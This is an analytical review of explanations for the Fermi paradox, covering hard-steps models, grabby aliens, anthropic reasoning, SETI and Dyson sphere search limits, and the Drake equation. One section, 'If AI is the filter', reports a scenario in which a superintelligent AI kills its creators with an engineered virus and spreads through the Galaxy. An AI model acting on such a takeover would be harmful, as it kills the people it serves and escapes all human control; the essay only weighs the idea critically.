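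*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) examines the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, cells with a nucleus, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, whereas image-forming eyes evolved perhaps 40 times. The gaps between the five average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest. This is roughly the even spacing the theory predicts.

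Mills and colleagues propose another explanation for the long wait. Perhaps animals, for example, were quite likely to evolve once the Earth's surface could support them, but the surface took billions of years to change. Carter had written that it was hard to think of a reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed, and a slowly changing planet would be one. A step that seems to have happened only once also need not have been improbable. Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out, or the first to take it may have left no room for a second. Mills and colleagues present their explanation as a testable alternative to the hard-steps theory, not a refutation of it.

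Even a partial delay greatly reduces the estimated number of hard steps. Suppose slow, predictable changes to the planet took up 3 billion of the Earth's 5.4 billion habitable years. The 1.1 billion years remaining would then imply 1.2 hard steps instead of 3.9. With so few steps, long-lived planets have a much smaller advantage, and the date of our appearance is much less surprising unless such planets are very common and stay habitable for a very long time.

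If there were no hard steps, the grabby aliens model would lose its main evidence, but Hart's question would become harder to answer. Civilisations should then be fairly common on planets like the Earth, many of which are older than ours, and something other than rarity would have to explain why none have come here.

Hanson and colleagues point out that the same mathematics has been a standard account of cancer since the 1950s. A human cancer typically requires six or seven unlikely mutations in one cell, and the risk rises with age roughly as the power law predicts. Cancer shows that such a process can occur in nature. Doctors could confirm the law for cancer because they had many patients of different ages, but biologists cannot test it in the same way for the evolution of life because they have only one planet to study.

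### Two rules for learning from our own existence

The argument from our date treats us as a random draw from some group. Philosophers disagree about whether this is legitimate, and there are two main rules for doing it. Under the self-sampling assumption, we reason as if we were drawn at random from the observers who actually exist. Under the self-indication assumption, we reason as if we were drawn at random from all the observers who might have existed, which favours theories with more observers.

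Suppose two theories of a large region of space are equally probable at first. On the crowded theory, 1,000 civilisations eventually reach our stage, 100 of them by today. On the sparse theory, ten do, five of them by today. For simplicity, every civilisation has the same number of members.

Under self-sampling, the probability of our early date is the share of civilisations that appear this early, which is 10% on the crowded theory and 50% on the sparse one. Our date therefore makes the sparse theory five times as probable as the crowded one, raising its probability to 83%.

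Self-indication weights each theory by the number of civilisations that appear this early. That number is 100 on the crowded theory and five on the sparse one, so the crowded theory becomes 20 times as probable as the other, with a probability of 95%. The 900 civilisations that appear later make no difference, because they don't reduce the number in our position.

Hanson and colleagues in effect use self-sampling, with the starting dates of civilisations as the group. They need something like it, because under self-indication a future full of civilisations around dim stars wouldn't make our early date surprising. But self-sampling doesn't clearly support the grabby aliens theory either. The table uses invented figures to compare three theories that start out equally probable.

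| Theory | Share of civilisations as early as ours | Chance of an empty sky | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dim stars have habitable planets, and nobody expands | 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% |
| Dim stars have habitable planets, and expanders set a deadline | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| Dim stars have no habitable planets, and nobody expands | 50% | 100% | 67% |

The date of our appearance nearly rules out the first theory but doesn't help to choose between the other two. The empty sky favours the one without expanders. Hanson and colleagues reply that dim stars are a poor explanation. Planets around such stars may suffer from flares or always keep the same side towards the star, but concluding that nothing intelligent could evolve there requires assuming that it must evolve much as it did here. On an ocean world, for instance, most of these problems might not matter. That seems a fair reason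 to give the third theory a lower starting probability, though not a negligible one.

An independent replication in 2022 used a range of starting assumptions instead of single best estimates, and found a similar pattern. Under self-sampling, it gave a probability of roughly 85% that no grabby civilisation will arise anywhere we could ever reach, apart from any that we start ourselves. This reversed the original conclusion. The result depended heavily on whether planets around dim stars can support advanced life, and anyone certain that they can should still expect grabby civilisations. Under self-indication, the replication found that there will almost certainly be many grabby civilisations, whatever is true of dim stars.

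Another objection in the replication is that the original argument uses two different comparison groups. The Earth's remaining time is evidence for several hard steps only if we compare ourselves with civilisations on planets that last about as long as the Earth, but our date is surprising only if we compare ourselves with civilisations on all planets, including those that last for trillions of years. If we use the larger group, the fact that we live on a short-lived planet is evidence against the combination of many hard steps and many long-lived habitable planets, and the puzzle requires both. There may be other grounds for believing in several hard steps, such as the complexity of even the simplest cells, but then the support for the model has to come from biology rather than from timing.

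### What self-indication predicts

Olson works out what follows from self-indication. If an average of x expanding civilisations should have reached any given place by now, the chance that none has reached it is e⁻ˣ.

Olson begins by treating every order of magnitude of x as equally likely, which makes the probability density proportional to 1/x. Self-indication multiplies this by the number of civilisations in our position, which is proportional to xe⁻ˣ. The factor of x arises because expanders grow out of civilisations at our stage, so more of one suggests more of the other. The factor of e⁻ˣ arises because we could only have appeared somewhere that no expander had reached. The x cancels the 1/x, leaving a density of e⁻ˣ, which has a mean of 1.

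So if expanders travel at a fraction v of the speed of light, the average number whose light has reached us is 1/v³ − 1, and the chance of at least one is 1 − v³.

| Speed, as a share of the speed of light | Chance that at least one is visible | Average number visible |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | 36 |
| 50% | 88% | 7 |
| 80% | 49% | 0.95 |
| 90% | 27% | 0.37 |

At high speeds this roughly agrees with the result from self-sampling. Olson used self-sampling in the earlier *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations and the cosmological expansion* (2015), and found that the average number visible was below one in every scenario with expansion at 90% of the speed of light. Very fast expanders arrive soon after their light does, which explains both results.

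The problem with the table is that it uses so little evidence. Provided that we were uncertain enough beforehand, the formulas don't depend on how often planets form, how hard it is for life to begin or exactly how uncertain we were. A failed search would also do little to change the long-run forecast. If astronomers surveyed the whole sky and found no expanders, someone who accepted self-indication should still expect life to fill about 95% of the universe in the end, assuming Olson's model of planet formation and expansion at half the speed of light.

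In the presumptuous philosopher thought experiment, a philosopher trusts self-indication so much that they keep favouring whichever theory has the most observers, however much experimental evidence builds up against it. Olson's argument is less extreme, because too many expanders would have left no room for us, but Olson still considers self-indication its weakest part. That seems right. A rule that can narrow a guess from 100 orders of magnitude to about three, using little more than the fact that we exist in an apparently empty galaxy, needs better support than anyone has given it.

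### Why are we not expanders?

If grabby civilisations will fill the universe, most of the people who ever live will presumably live in them. Barta (2023), in *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox*, argues that self-sampling therefore counts against the model. Suppose one civilisation in a thousand becomes grabby, and that its population over all time is a billion times that of a civilisation at our stage. A random observer then has about a one in a million chance of belonging to a civilisation at our stage. The model was meant to explain why we are surprisingly early, but by this reasoning our position is more surprising with the model than without it.

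Hanson and colleagues can answer that they are sampling the starting dates of civilisations, not individual observers, so colonists don't count. Barta replies that if we may leave out colonists because we know we aren't colonists, we may leave out civilisations around dim stars for the same reason. If we compare ourselves only with civilisations around stars like the Sun, our date is ordinary and we don't need grabby aliens to explain it. The grabby aliens argument therefore needs a group that includes civilisations around dim stars but excludes colonists. One can define such a group, but it is hard to see why our existence should be a random draw from it.

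Barta considers several alternatives. We could give up self-sampling, in which case our early date would need no explanation. Giving up hard steps, or accepting that dim stars have no habitable planets, would weaken the case for a deadline. Or there could be grabby civilisations with hardly anyone in them. They might be fleets of robots that send energy home, or unconscious AI systems, or they might have set off a physical process that spreads through space and destroys everything. Barta finds none of these appealing, and thinks it odd to imagine civilisations that spread everywhere but don't populate the territory. This seems less odd if the expanders are machines, which could have many reasons to collect matter and energy without creating anyone to enjoy them.

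The objection has no force under self-indication. A theory with a billion times as many observers gets a billion times the weight, which exactly offsets our being a smaller share of them. This is little help to Hanson and colleagues, because the same rule removes the puzzle they began with. Barta's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust the date of our appearance as evidence for grabby civilisations, but it does little to show that there are none.

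### If AI is the filter

In 1998 Hanson used the name Great Filter for whatever makes it so rare for dead matter to become a civilisation that spreads through space. The filter might be a hard step in our past or a disaster in our future. Garrett (2024) proposes that it is AI in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*. Civilisations everywhere would develop superintelligent AI within decades, but would need much longer to establish themselves on a second planet. If the AI destroys them before they do, a technological civilisation lasts only 100 to 200 years.

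Garrett uses the Drake equation to compare this with the absence of detected signals. The equation estimates the number of civilisations we could detect by multiplying the rate at which they arise by how long they last. On optimistic assumptions about life, the Galaxy produces one civilisation every hundred years. If each lasts 100 to 200 years, only one or two exist at any time, which would explain why radio searches have found nothing.

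That may explain why nobody is transmitting, but not why nobody has arrived. In one of Garrett's scenarios, a superintelligent AI kills its makers, perhaps with an engineered virus, because they use up energy and space, but the AI itself survives. Garrett remarks that a machine civilisation would be especially well suited to spreading through the Galaxy. If it did so, it would be one of the expanders that Hart expected to find here.

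Garrett's figures show how strong the filter must be. A new civilisation every hundred years for 5 billion years comes to 50 million civilisations. If just one in a million left behind an AI that spread through the Galaxy, there should have been about 50 such AIs by now. For an even chance of none, the chance of a given civilisation leaving one would have to be about 1 in 72 million.

If AI is the filter, almost every AI must also die, stay at home or spread without being noticed. Garrett writes of an end to both the biological and the machine civilisation, but the only mechanism he offers is a war, perhaps nuclear, that AI-controlled weapons start before any AI can survive without people. Some civilisations could plausibly end that way, but it is much harder to believe that nearly all of them do when a superintelligence that could survive alone is supposed to be only decades away. An AI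 with limited aims might stay at home, but nearly all AIs would need to have limited aims.

The absence of expanding AI is easier to explain if civilisations are rare. Garrett notes that biologists tend to give much lower odds for life and intelligence than astronomers do. If the true rate is a million times lower, the Galaxy has produced only about 50 civilisations in 5 billion years. Each could then have a 1.4% chance of producing an expanding AI, and there would still be an even chance that none had done so. But in that case the rarity of life and intelligence already explains the silence. If civilisations last 100 to 200 years, two would almost never exist at once, even if AI were harmless and something else ended them.

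Garrett recommends regulating AI strictly and settling other planets. There are good reasons for regulating AI that don't depend on aliens. Settlements would help against a disaster that the AI doesn't survive, but an AI better suited to space than we are could follow the settlers.

The silence is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous AI is. It counts against civilisations being common and regularly losing control to machines that then expand visibly. We could see no such expansion because civilisations keep control, because their machines don't expand, or because there are hardly any civilisations. The silence fits better with disasters that leave nothing behind to expand, such as a nuclear war with no survivors.

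## What the silence of the sky can and cannot show

Different people cite the sky's silence as evidence that advanced civilisations hide, are rare or die young. How strongly it supports each explanation depends on what astronomers would have found if that explanation were false.

### How much a failed search counts

By the usual rule for updating, a failed search multiplies the odds that a star hosts a transmitter by 1 − d, where d is the probability that the search would detect a transmitter if there were one. If the probability was p beforehand, it becomes

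p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

How much a failed search should lower the estimated probability that a civilisation exists depends heavily on the chance that the search would have detected it. If the estimate starts at 50%, a failed search lowers it to about 1% when the chance of detection was 99%, to 33% when it was 50%, and only to 49.7% when it was 1%. *Deconstructing Alien Hunting* (Kipping and Wright, 2023) calls a search "impotent" if it had no chance of a detection, because nobody can learn anything from its failure.

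Suppose that if any stars have transmitters, every fraction of stars from 0 to 1 is equally likely to have them. A perfect search of one star that finds nothing then only halves the odds that any star has one, because the transmitters may be around other stars. Nine such failures reduce the odds tenfold. If each search has only a 1% chance of detecting a transmitter that is there, the same reduction takes about 1,000 stars. But the starting assumption is optimistic, since it gives even odds that more than half of all stars have transmitters if any do. Someone who expects one star in a million to have one learns almost nothing from 1,000 failures, however good the telescope.

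Many weak searches combine into strong evidence only if they miss for independent reasons. If every civilisation uses a channel that no one monitors, the thousandth search fails for the same reason as the first. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) allows for this with a probability s that all the observations fail for a common reason. If civilisations exist, the probability of silence is then s + (1 − s)x, where x is the probability of silence without a common failure. If s is 20%, silence cannot lower the odds that civilisations exist by more than a factor of five, even if astronomers search every star in the Galaxy.

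### Three explanations, one silence

In this invented example, a survey finds nothing. It would have had a 90% chance of finding something if civilisations were common and conspicuous, and no chance under the other three hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of silence | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilisations are common and conspicuous | 40% | 10% | 6% |
| Civilisations are common but hide | 10% | 100% | 16% |
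| Civilisations are rare | 30% | 100% | 47% |
| Civilisations die young | 20% | 100% | 31% |

The silence raises the probabilities of hiding, rarity and early death by the same factor. It is therefore evidence for the dark forest argument, but rarity is still three times as probable as hiding, as it was before the survey.

To distinguish between the three hypotheses, we need either another kind of evidence, such as research on the origin of life, or an observation for which they predict different results. Suppose hidden civilisations leak enough heat that the survey had a one in five chance of noticing one. The probability of silence if they are hiding is then 80%. This makes the probability that they are hiding 13% instead of 16%, and it is lower only because astronomers can test this version of the hypothesis.

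### What radio searches have excluded

Wright, Kanodia and Lubar (2018), in *How Much SETI Has Been Done?*, argue that no one has established that the sky is silent. They define a "cosmic haystack" with eight dimensions: three for position in space, and one each for the telescope's sensitivity and the signal's frequency, bandwidth, repetition rate and polarisation. It extends about 33,000 light years from the Earth and covers frequencies from 10 megahertz to 115 gigahertz. Its weakest transmitters match the Arecibo planetary radar in effective power, the power a transmitter would need to produce the same signal if it broadcast equally in all directions. The searches they added up had covered about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ of this haystack. If the haystack were the Earth's oceans, the searched part would be about 8,000 litres, the volume of a small swimming pool.

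The figure depends heavily on the haystack's boundaries. Halving the maximum distance alone would make the haystack 32 times smaller. An earlier estimate by the astronomer Jill Tarter and colleagues used a different haystack. According to *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019), that estimate ranged from 0.07 millilitres to 2,100 litres of ocean, depending on how long transmitters last.

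*Strategies for Maximizing Detection Rate in Radio SETI* (2021) makes the more basic objection that the calculation ignores where signals are likely to be. Much of the haystack may have almost no chance of containing one. The tiny fraction shows that astronomers haven't looked everywhere, but it isn't a probability of detection, so we can't use it as d in the formula.

A limit on one specified kind of transmitter is more useful. If a search of n stars finds nothing, then with 95% confidence the fraction of stars that host such a transmitter is below about

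3 / (nηD)

where η is the share of detectable signals that the software actually finds, and D is the share of the time that the transmitter points at us. Margot (2026), in *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches*, applies the exact version of this formula to observations that took in 70,857 stars. The software picked out about 100 million signals, all of them human. Margot concludes that fewer than 6.3 stars in 100,000 within 20,000 light years host a transmitter that the search could detect. That means one that is always on, broadcasts between 1.15 and 1.73 gigahertz, and has over 2,000 times Arecibo's effective power. If transmitters point at us only 1% of the time, the limit rises to 0.63% of stars.

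Mason, Garrett and Siemion (2025), in *Simulating the Stellar Bycatch*, get a tighter limit from older Breakthrough Listen data. A radio telescope aimed at one star also receives signals from everything behind it, so they used a model of the Galaxy to estimate that the survey had covered about 6.2 million stars. An earlier analysis, using a star catalogue, had found 288,315. They conclude that at most about one stellar system in 100,000 within 8,000 light years has a powerful transmitter that is nearly always on.

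This limit applies to signals whose frequency hardly changes. A signal sent from a planet usually drifts in frequency because the planet is accelerating, and the drift spreads the signal over a range of frequencies. Margot added 10,000 artificial signals to real data and recovered 94% of them. A simulation of a widely used alternative method recovered 25% of signals drifting by 2 hertz per second and under 6% of those drifting by almost 9. If a search recovered only a quarter of the signals, a limit of one in 100,000 would weaken to about one in 25,000.

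Even the tighter limit allows a million such transmitters in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025), which considers signals from whole galaxies, lists four ways a galaxy can produce a null result. The galaxy may have no broadcasts, but it may also lie outside the survey, lie inside the survey but beyond what the survey could detect, or have only undetectable broadcasts.

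### Looking for waste heat

A search for heat doesn't require a civilisation to send signals. A civilisation that uses a great deal of starlight must eventually release the energy, which at ordinary temperatures would leave as infrared radiation. Wright and colleagues cite a 2015 survey of 100,000 galaxies, led by Roger Griffith, that found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85% of the starlight. They call this a weak limit, which seems fair, since a civilisation could occupy an entire galaxy and use only a tenth of its light. The grabby aliens model requires visible changes to galaxies, but they don't have to be this large.

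In our Galaxy, astronomers look for Dyson spheres, hypothetical structures around a star that collect much of its light. A star with a partial Dyson sphere would look too dim in visible light and too bright in the infrared. The Swedish-led Project Hephaistos searches for such stars. In 2022 it analysed over 100 million stars and found that, in the most favourable case, at most about one in 100,000 could have a partial Dyson sphere. The limit was much weaker for spheres that covered less of the star.

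Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) then looked for individual stars that might have Dyson spheres, in *Project Hephaistos*. They began with about 5 million stars within 1,000 light years and kept the roughly 320,000 that an infrared space telescope, WISE, had detected at its two longest wavelengths. They compared each with 220,745 models of stars whose Dyson spheres intercepted at least 10% of their light, and about 11,000 fitted reasonably well. A neural network removed stars in dusty nebulae, and further checks, including a look at the images, left seven. All seven were red dwarfs, and no known natural process easily explained their extra infrared light.

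At these wavelengths, WISE can't separate objects less than about 6 to 12 arcseconds apart, so a dusty galaxy far behind a star could make the star look too bright in the infrared. In 2025, radio observations showed that this had happened to candidate G, which has an active galaxy just over 5 arcseconds away. The James Webb Space Telescope observed candidates D and E later that year. In a later paper from the project, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) report that each has a bright infrared galaxy about 1 arcsecond away, and that the stars themselves show no sign of extra infrared light. A Dyson sphere would have appeared less than about 0.01 arcseconds wide, so it couldn't have looked like a separate object.

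Suazo and colleagues estimated in 2024 that background galaxies could explain only a few of the candidates. They calculated that a suitable galaxy lies within 3.25 arcseconds of about 12 stars in every million, and applied this rate to the roughly 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the long wavelengths, which gives two or three coincidences. Zackrisson and colleagues explain that this was the wrong sample to use, since WISE may have detected some of those stars only because a galaxy behind them supplied the light. Applying the same rate to all 5 million stars gives about 60 coincidences. That figure is too high, because other checks would have caught some of these galaxies, but it shows how a selection rule can collect the coincidences it is meant to exclude.

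Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, went through older images of the remaining stars. They found strong evidence of background galaxies near B and C and suggestive evidence near A. That leaves F, where they found no obvious sign of one. They found no obvious sign near D or E either, so their failure to find a galaxy behind F is weak evidence that there isn't one.

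Explaining away all seven candidates wouldn't show that none of the 5 million stars has a Dyson sphere. We would also need to know how many real Dyson spheres the filters would have rejected, much as Margot measured how many artificial signals the radio software missed.

### Dissolving the Fermi paradox

The limits above concern what astronomers have looked for. Sandberg (who also co-wrote the aestivation paper), Drexler and Ord ask whether we had good reason to expect to find anything.

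The usual argument for many civilisations multiplies together a best guess for the chance of each thing that has to happen. In the paper's simplified example, nine factors determine the chance that a civilisation arises around a given star, and each could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the middle value of 0.1 for all nine gives a chance of one in a billion per star. With 100 billion stars, we would then expect 100 civilisations, and the chance of there being none would be about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

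If each factor varies over its whole range, the average number of civilisations is still 100, but a few very crowded galaxies account for much of that average. The typical case has only about nine civilisations, and in 21% of cases the galaxy is empty. Multiplying best guesses therefore gives the right average but greatly underestimates the probability of silence.

To apply this to the real Galaxy, Sandberg and colleagues use the Drake equation in full:

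N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

N is the expected number of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy. R is the number of stars that form each year, f_p the share with planets, and n_e the number of habitable planets in each such system. The next three factors are the shares of those planets that develop life, of inhabited planets that develop intelligence, and of intelligent species that become detectable. L is the number of years they stay detectable.

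"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses the Drake equation to estimate the number of civilisations in our galaxy in two ways. The first draws a published estimate for each factor at random, multiplies these together, and repeats the process many times. The expected number of civilisations is below one in 30% of cases. The second sets its own ranges for six of the seven factors, with every order of magnitude in a range equally likely: 1 to 100 for the number of stars formed per year (R), 0.1 to 1 for both the fraction of stars with planets (f_p) and the number of habitable planets around each of those stars (n_e), 0.001 to 1 for the fraction of planets with life where intelligence evolves (f_i), 0.01 to 1 for the fraction of those that produce a detectable civilisation (f_c), and 100 to 10 billion for the number of years it stays detectable (L).

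They treated the origin of life differently. If life begins at a rate λ in each unit of suitable material per year, and a planet has a volume V of this material for t years, the chance that life begins there is

f_l = 1 − e^(−λVt)

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" estimates the expected number of origins of life on a habitable planet as λVt, where λ is the rate at which life arises per unit volume and time, V is the volume of suitable material, and t is the time available. The paper treats t as uncertain by about three orders of magnitude and V by at least 20. The uncertainty about λ is far larger, because the time needed to find a working molecule by blind search grows exponentially with the molecule's size. The paper therefore gives λVt a median of one origin of life per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude.

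With these inputs, N has a mean of 27 million but a median of 0.32. "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" treats the probability that N is below one as the probability that we are alone in the Galaxy, and puts it at 52%. The probability that we are alone in the observable universe is 38%.

### How much depends on the origin of life

The standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude accounts for most of this result. It implies a 42% chance that life begins on fewer than one habitable planet in ten billion, even before considering any observations of the sky. Sandberg and colleagues point out that their conclusion hardly changes if the median rate is ten billion times higher, but this is only because ten orders of magnitude is small compared with a standard deviation of 50.

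A critic could reasonably want a narrower range of rates. The very low rates come from treating chemistry as a blind search, but proteins fold quickly because evolution has shaped them so that they don't have to search blindly. Something similar might have guided chemistry before life began. Sandberg and colleagues call any such mechanism speculative, and no one has shown how it would work, but our ignorance of it isn't evidence that life is extremely rare. Life also appeared fairly early in the Earth's history, which suggests that it begins easily. Sandberg and colleagues consider this weak evidence, because observers might find themselves only on planets where life began early enough for them to evolve.

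If the uncertainty about how life begins had a standard deviation of only five orders of magnitude, with everything else unchanged, the probability that we are alone in the Galaxy would fall from 52% to about 31%, and the probability that we are alone in the observable universe would fall from 38% to under 1%. So an empty Galaxy shouldn't surprise us even with much less uncertainty, but a substantial probability of an empty universe depends on that uncertainty being extreme.

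Sandberg and colleagues then update on what astronomers have seen.

| Observation | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation around 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within about 60 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide energy use in 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| No settlement of our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

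Failed searches of nearby stars hardly change the probabilities. The absence of settlers, Hart's Fact A, changes them most, but it also relies most on assumptions about how civilisations behave. It is strong evidence only if they tend to spread and settle permanently. Wright and colleagues doubt that they settle permanently. Humans can cross the Earth in days and have had aircraft for decades, yet most places on Earth show no obvious sign of us. Alien machines could also be in the Solar System without our knowing, because astronomers have hardly looked for them.

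Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence is mainly evidence that life is rare, and only weak evidence that we will soon go extinct. In their analysis, the observations lower the median share of planets with life by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, but lower the median lifetime of civilisations by a factor of at most about two. They acknowledge that this could change if the uncertainty about the steps that led to us were less than seven orders of magnitude, so this conclusion too depends on the origin of life.

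They also share Hart's objection to explanations that allow exceptions. Their average is 27 million civilisations, so a mechanism that silenced 99% of them would still leave 270,000. Such a mechanism could be enough in a thinly populated galaxy, but the effect would be the same if life arose 100 times less often, and that wouldn't require 99% of civilisations to behave alike.

### Hypotheses that fit any result

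Some explanations of the silence are compatible with almost any observation. Kipping and Wright point out that sufficiently elusive aliens can explain every failed search (unbounded avoidance capacity), and sufficiently advanced ones can explain every detection (unbounded explanatory capacity). If avoidance has no limit, d is zero and no search can detect such aliens.

The zoo hypothesis holds that older civilisations know about us and deliberately leave us alone. If they hide perfectly, we would see no sign of them, just as if civilisations were rare, so silence doesn't favour either explanation. If supporters add that these civilisations could reveal themselves at any time, silence becomes evidence against the hypothesis. For example, if there was an even chance that they would have appeared by now, their absence halves the odds of the zoo hypothesis relative to the view that civilisations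 are rare. *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* (2015) suggests contacting them directly, but getting no reply would count only against versions of the hypothesis in which they are willing to answer.

*Too Damned Quiet?* (2011) suggests that something like natural selection might favour inconspicuous civilisations, whether or not they choose to hide, and concedes that this may be impossible to test any time soon. It is still slightly easier to test than the idea that every civilisation decides to hide. If conspicuous civilisations keep appearing and others keep removing them, there should be some, including us, that nobody has removed yet. A large enough survey might detect one, but it would find nothing if every civilisation had successfully hidden.

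Other hypotheses make more specific predictions. Reiss and Feng (2025), in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, imagine a civilisation that orbits very close to a giant black hole, where time passes more slowly, so that its members live to see the results of long journeys. A steady signal from such an orbit would drift downwards in frequency. The nearest giant black hole is at the centre of the Galaxy, so astronomers know where to look and what kind of signal to look for. Margot's search could detect a transmitter there with the effective power of about 4,130 Arecibos, provided the drift was within the range the software covers. The aestivation hypothesis was similarly specific in predicting that sleeping civilisations would keep galaxies apart.

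We would learn very little about civilisations in general from a failed search for either. It would rule out one detailed scenario that few people thought likely, and most of that scenario's probability would shift to explanations that predict no signal.

### Why the first detection may be unusual

Kipping argues from the history of astronomy that the first civilisation we detect will probably be atypical, a claim he calls the Eschatian hypothesis. The first confirmed planets outside the Solar System orbited a pulsar, the remnant of a dead star, but as of December 2025 only eight of the 6,052 confirmed planets orbited pulsars. Of the first 22 planets found around ordinary stars, seven were giants in very tight orbits, although fewer than 1% of Sun-like stars have such a planet. About a third of the stars visible to the naked eye are evolved giants, which make up less than 1% of all stars.

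In his model, civilisations are normally quiet, but some are loud for part of their lives. A transmitter is visible out to a distance proportional to the square root of its power, so the volume of space in which astronomers could see it grows as the power to the 3/2. If a fraction η of civilisations are loud at any moment, the ratio of loud to quiet ones among those we can detect is about

η × (loud power / quiet power)^(3/2)

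If η is one in a million, most detections will be of loud civilisations as long as these are more than 10,000 times as powerful as quiet ones.

Kipping suggests that the loud phase may be brief because it is unsustainable, and may even be the civilisation's last. At present, humanity would be brightest during a global nuclear war. If every civilisation is loud for a millionth of its life, or about four days in 10,000 years, loud civilisations will dominate detections if they use at least 1% of their lifetime's energy in that phase. The required share rises to about 22% if only one civilisation in 100 ever becomes loud, and to almost all of its lifetime's energy if only one in 1,000 does.

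The model assumes that civilisations are spread evenly in all directions, but the Galaxy's disc is only about 1,000 light years thick. For signals visible much farther away than that, the number of civilisations in range grows with the area of the disc instead of the volume of space, which makes it proportional to the signal's power. Greater brightness then no longer makes up for shorter duration, and quiet civilisations should make up most of the detections. The hypothesis is therefore more plausible for faint signals seen nearby, or for outbursts bright enough to see from other galaxies, than for signals visible across much of our own.

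Kipping recommends surveys that watch the whole sky continuously for any unexplained change, instead of searching for one kind of signal. If such a survey found a civilisation in its last four days, we would learn that civilisations exist and that one of them ended badly, but very little about how the rest behave.

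## Tests of the method on agents and objects that can be observed

We can't yet observe how civilisations treat each other, but we can test similar reasoning on cases where the outcome is known. These include meetings between human societies that were strangers to each other, and experiments in which people and AI models play games of trust and fear. Astronomers also once had to generalise from a single planetary system, and could later check how accurate their generalisations were.

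### Encounters between human societies

People usually compare contact with an advanced civilisation to the European conquest of the Americas. The physicist Stephen Hawking likened a visit from aliens to the arrival of Columbus, which turned out badly for Native Americans. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. If a lead of a few centuries in weapons and ships could do that much harm, a lead of a million years would presumably do more.

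Technology only partly explains the Spanish victory. Smallpox killed a large share of the population, and tens of thousands of local allies fought beside the Spanish. A disease from another biosphere might not infect us, and a civilisation that only sends radio signals can't bring one.

Between 1405 and 1433, Chinese fleets much larger than Columbus's sailed as far as East Africa. They sometimes used force along the way, but they founded no colonies in Africa, and then the voyages stopped. Reasoning from these voyages leads to a different prediction about aliens than reasoning from Cortés's conquest of Mexico, and neither case shows which is the better guide.

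The anthropologist Kathryn Denning has criticised this kind of reasoning. Her *Ten Thousand Revolutions* describes two ways in which ideas about civilisations on Earth influence guesses about others. Some writers argue openly from a particular society or event, while others rely on general assumptions, which are harder to notice. For example, anyone who expects older civilisations to be larger and more powerful may be extending a trend from the past few centuries of human history. The title of Denning's *Impossible Predictions of the Unprecedented* (2013) describes the basic difficulty. If contact has no precedent, we can't know which features of past encounters would carry over.

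Some scholars still see value in historical analogy. Dick (2013), in *The Societal Impact of Extraterrestrial Life*, lists it among four ways in which history is relevant to the subject. NASA's *Archaeology, anthropology and interstellar communication* includes advice to treat such analogies as rough guides, and to prefer cases where ideas spread over cases where people physically met. Medieval Europe's recovery of Greek science from Arabic translations would be one such case. It is a closer analogy to receiving a radio message than Cortés's conquest of Mexico is, but it offers no evidence about a fleet of probes.

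Expectations about aliens also seem to follow the politics of the time. *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection* (Charbonneau, 2024) suggests that the field's birth during the Cold War may have led its founders to think about threats to human survival. Yet the philosopher Tony Milligan says in *Is the universe really a 'dark forest' full of hostile aliens* that much Soviet writing of the period assumed advanced civilisations would be comradely and have outgrown conflict. Neither expectation was based on evidence about aliens.

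Milligan mainly objects that the dark forest hypothesis relies on Darwin's idea of competition for survival without having Darwin's evidence. Darwin could study living things, but nobody has observed how aliens behave or whether civilisations compete. Milligan adds that real forests are unlike the dark forest because they are noisy and their species depend on one another, as flowers depend on birds for pollination.

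The point about evidence is stronger than the one about interdependence. Natural selection requires a population whose members differ, pass on their differences and survive at different rates, and we know of no such population of civilisations. This is a problem for any argument that selection would leave only silent or aggressive civilisations. It matters less to the argument from fear, which is about what a civilisation would decide if it found a neighbour. The point about interdependence is limited because flowers and birds evolved side by side, which civilisations hundreds of light years apart have not done, and because many forest animals do hide.

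### People playing for money

The claim that fear would push two civilisations into war relies partly on Carlsson and van Damme's result that slight differences in two players' information about the payoffs favour the risk-dominant equilibrium. Economists call these global games, and *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) checked whether people play them as predicted.

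An earlier version of the paper, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2002), gives the details. The 345 participants, mostly students in Frankfurt and Barcelona, played in groups of 15. In each situation they chose between a safe option, which paid 20 or 50 points, and a risky one. The risky option paid Y points, a random number between 10 and 90, if enough of the group chose it, and nothing otherwise. The higher Y was, the fewer people had to choose it. In some sessions everyone knew Y, and in others each player saw only a private estimate that could be wrong by up to 10 points.

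When Y is above the safe payoff, the group does best if everyone takes the risk, but a player who expects the others to be cautious should be cautious too. Two civilisations choosing whether to hold fire or strike face a similar problem.

The theory predicts a cut-off, a value of Y above which players take the risk. The table compares the prediction for private estimates with the cut-offs that Heinemann and colleagues observed. If everyone knows Y, the same reasoning gives predictions within about two points of these.

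| Safe payoff | People needed when Y is 50 | Best cut-off for the group | Predicted cut-off | Observed, private estimates | Observed, Y known to all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 20 | 32.4 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
| 20 | 8 | 20 | 41.8 | 44.2 | 40.5 |
| 50 | 5 | 50 | 61.0 | 52.8 | 51.6 |
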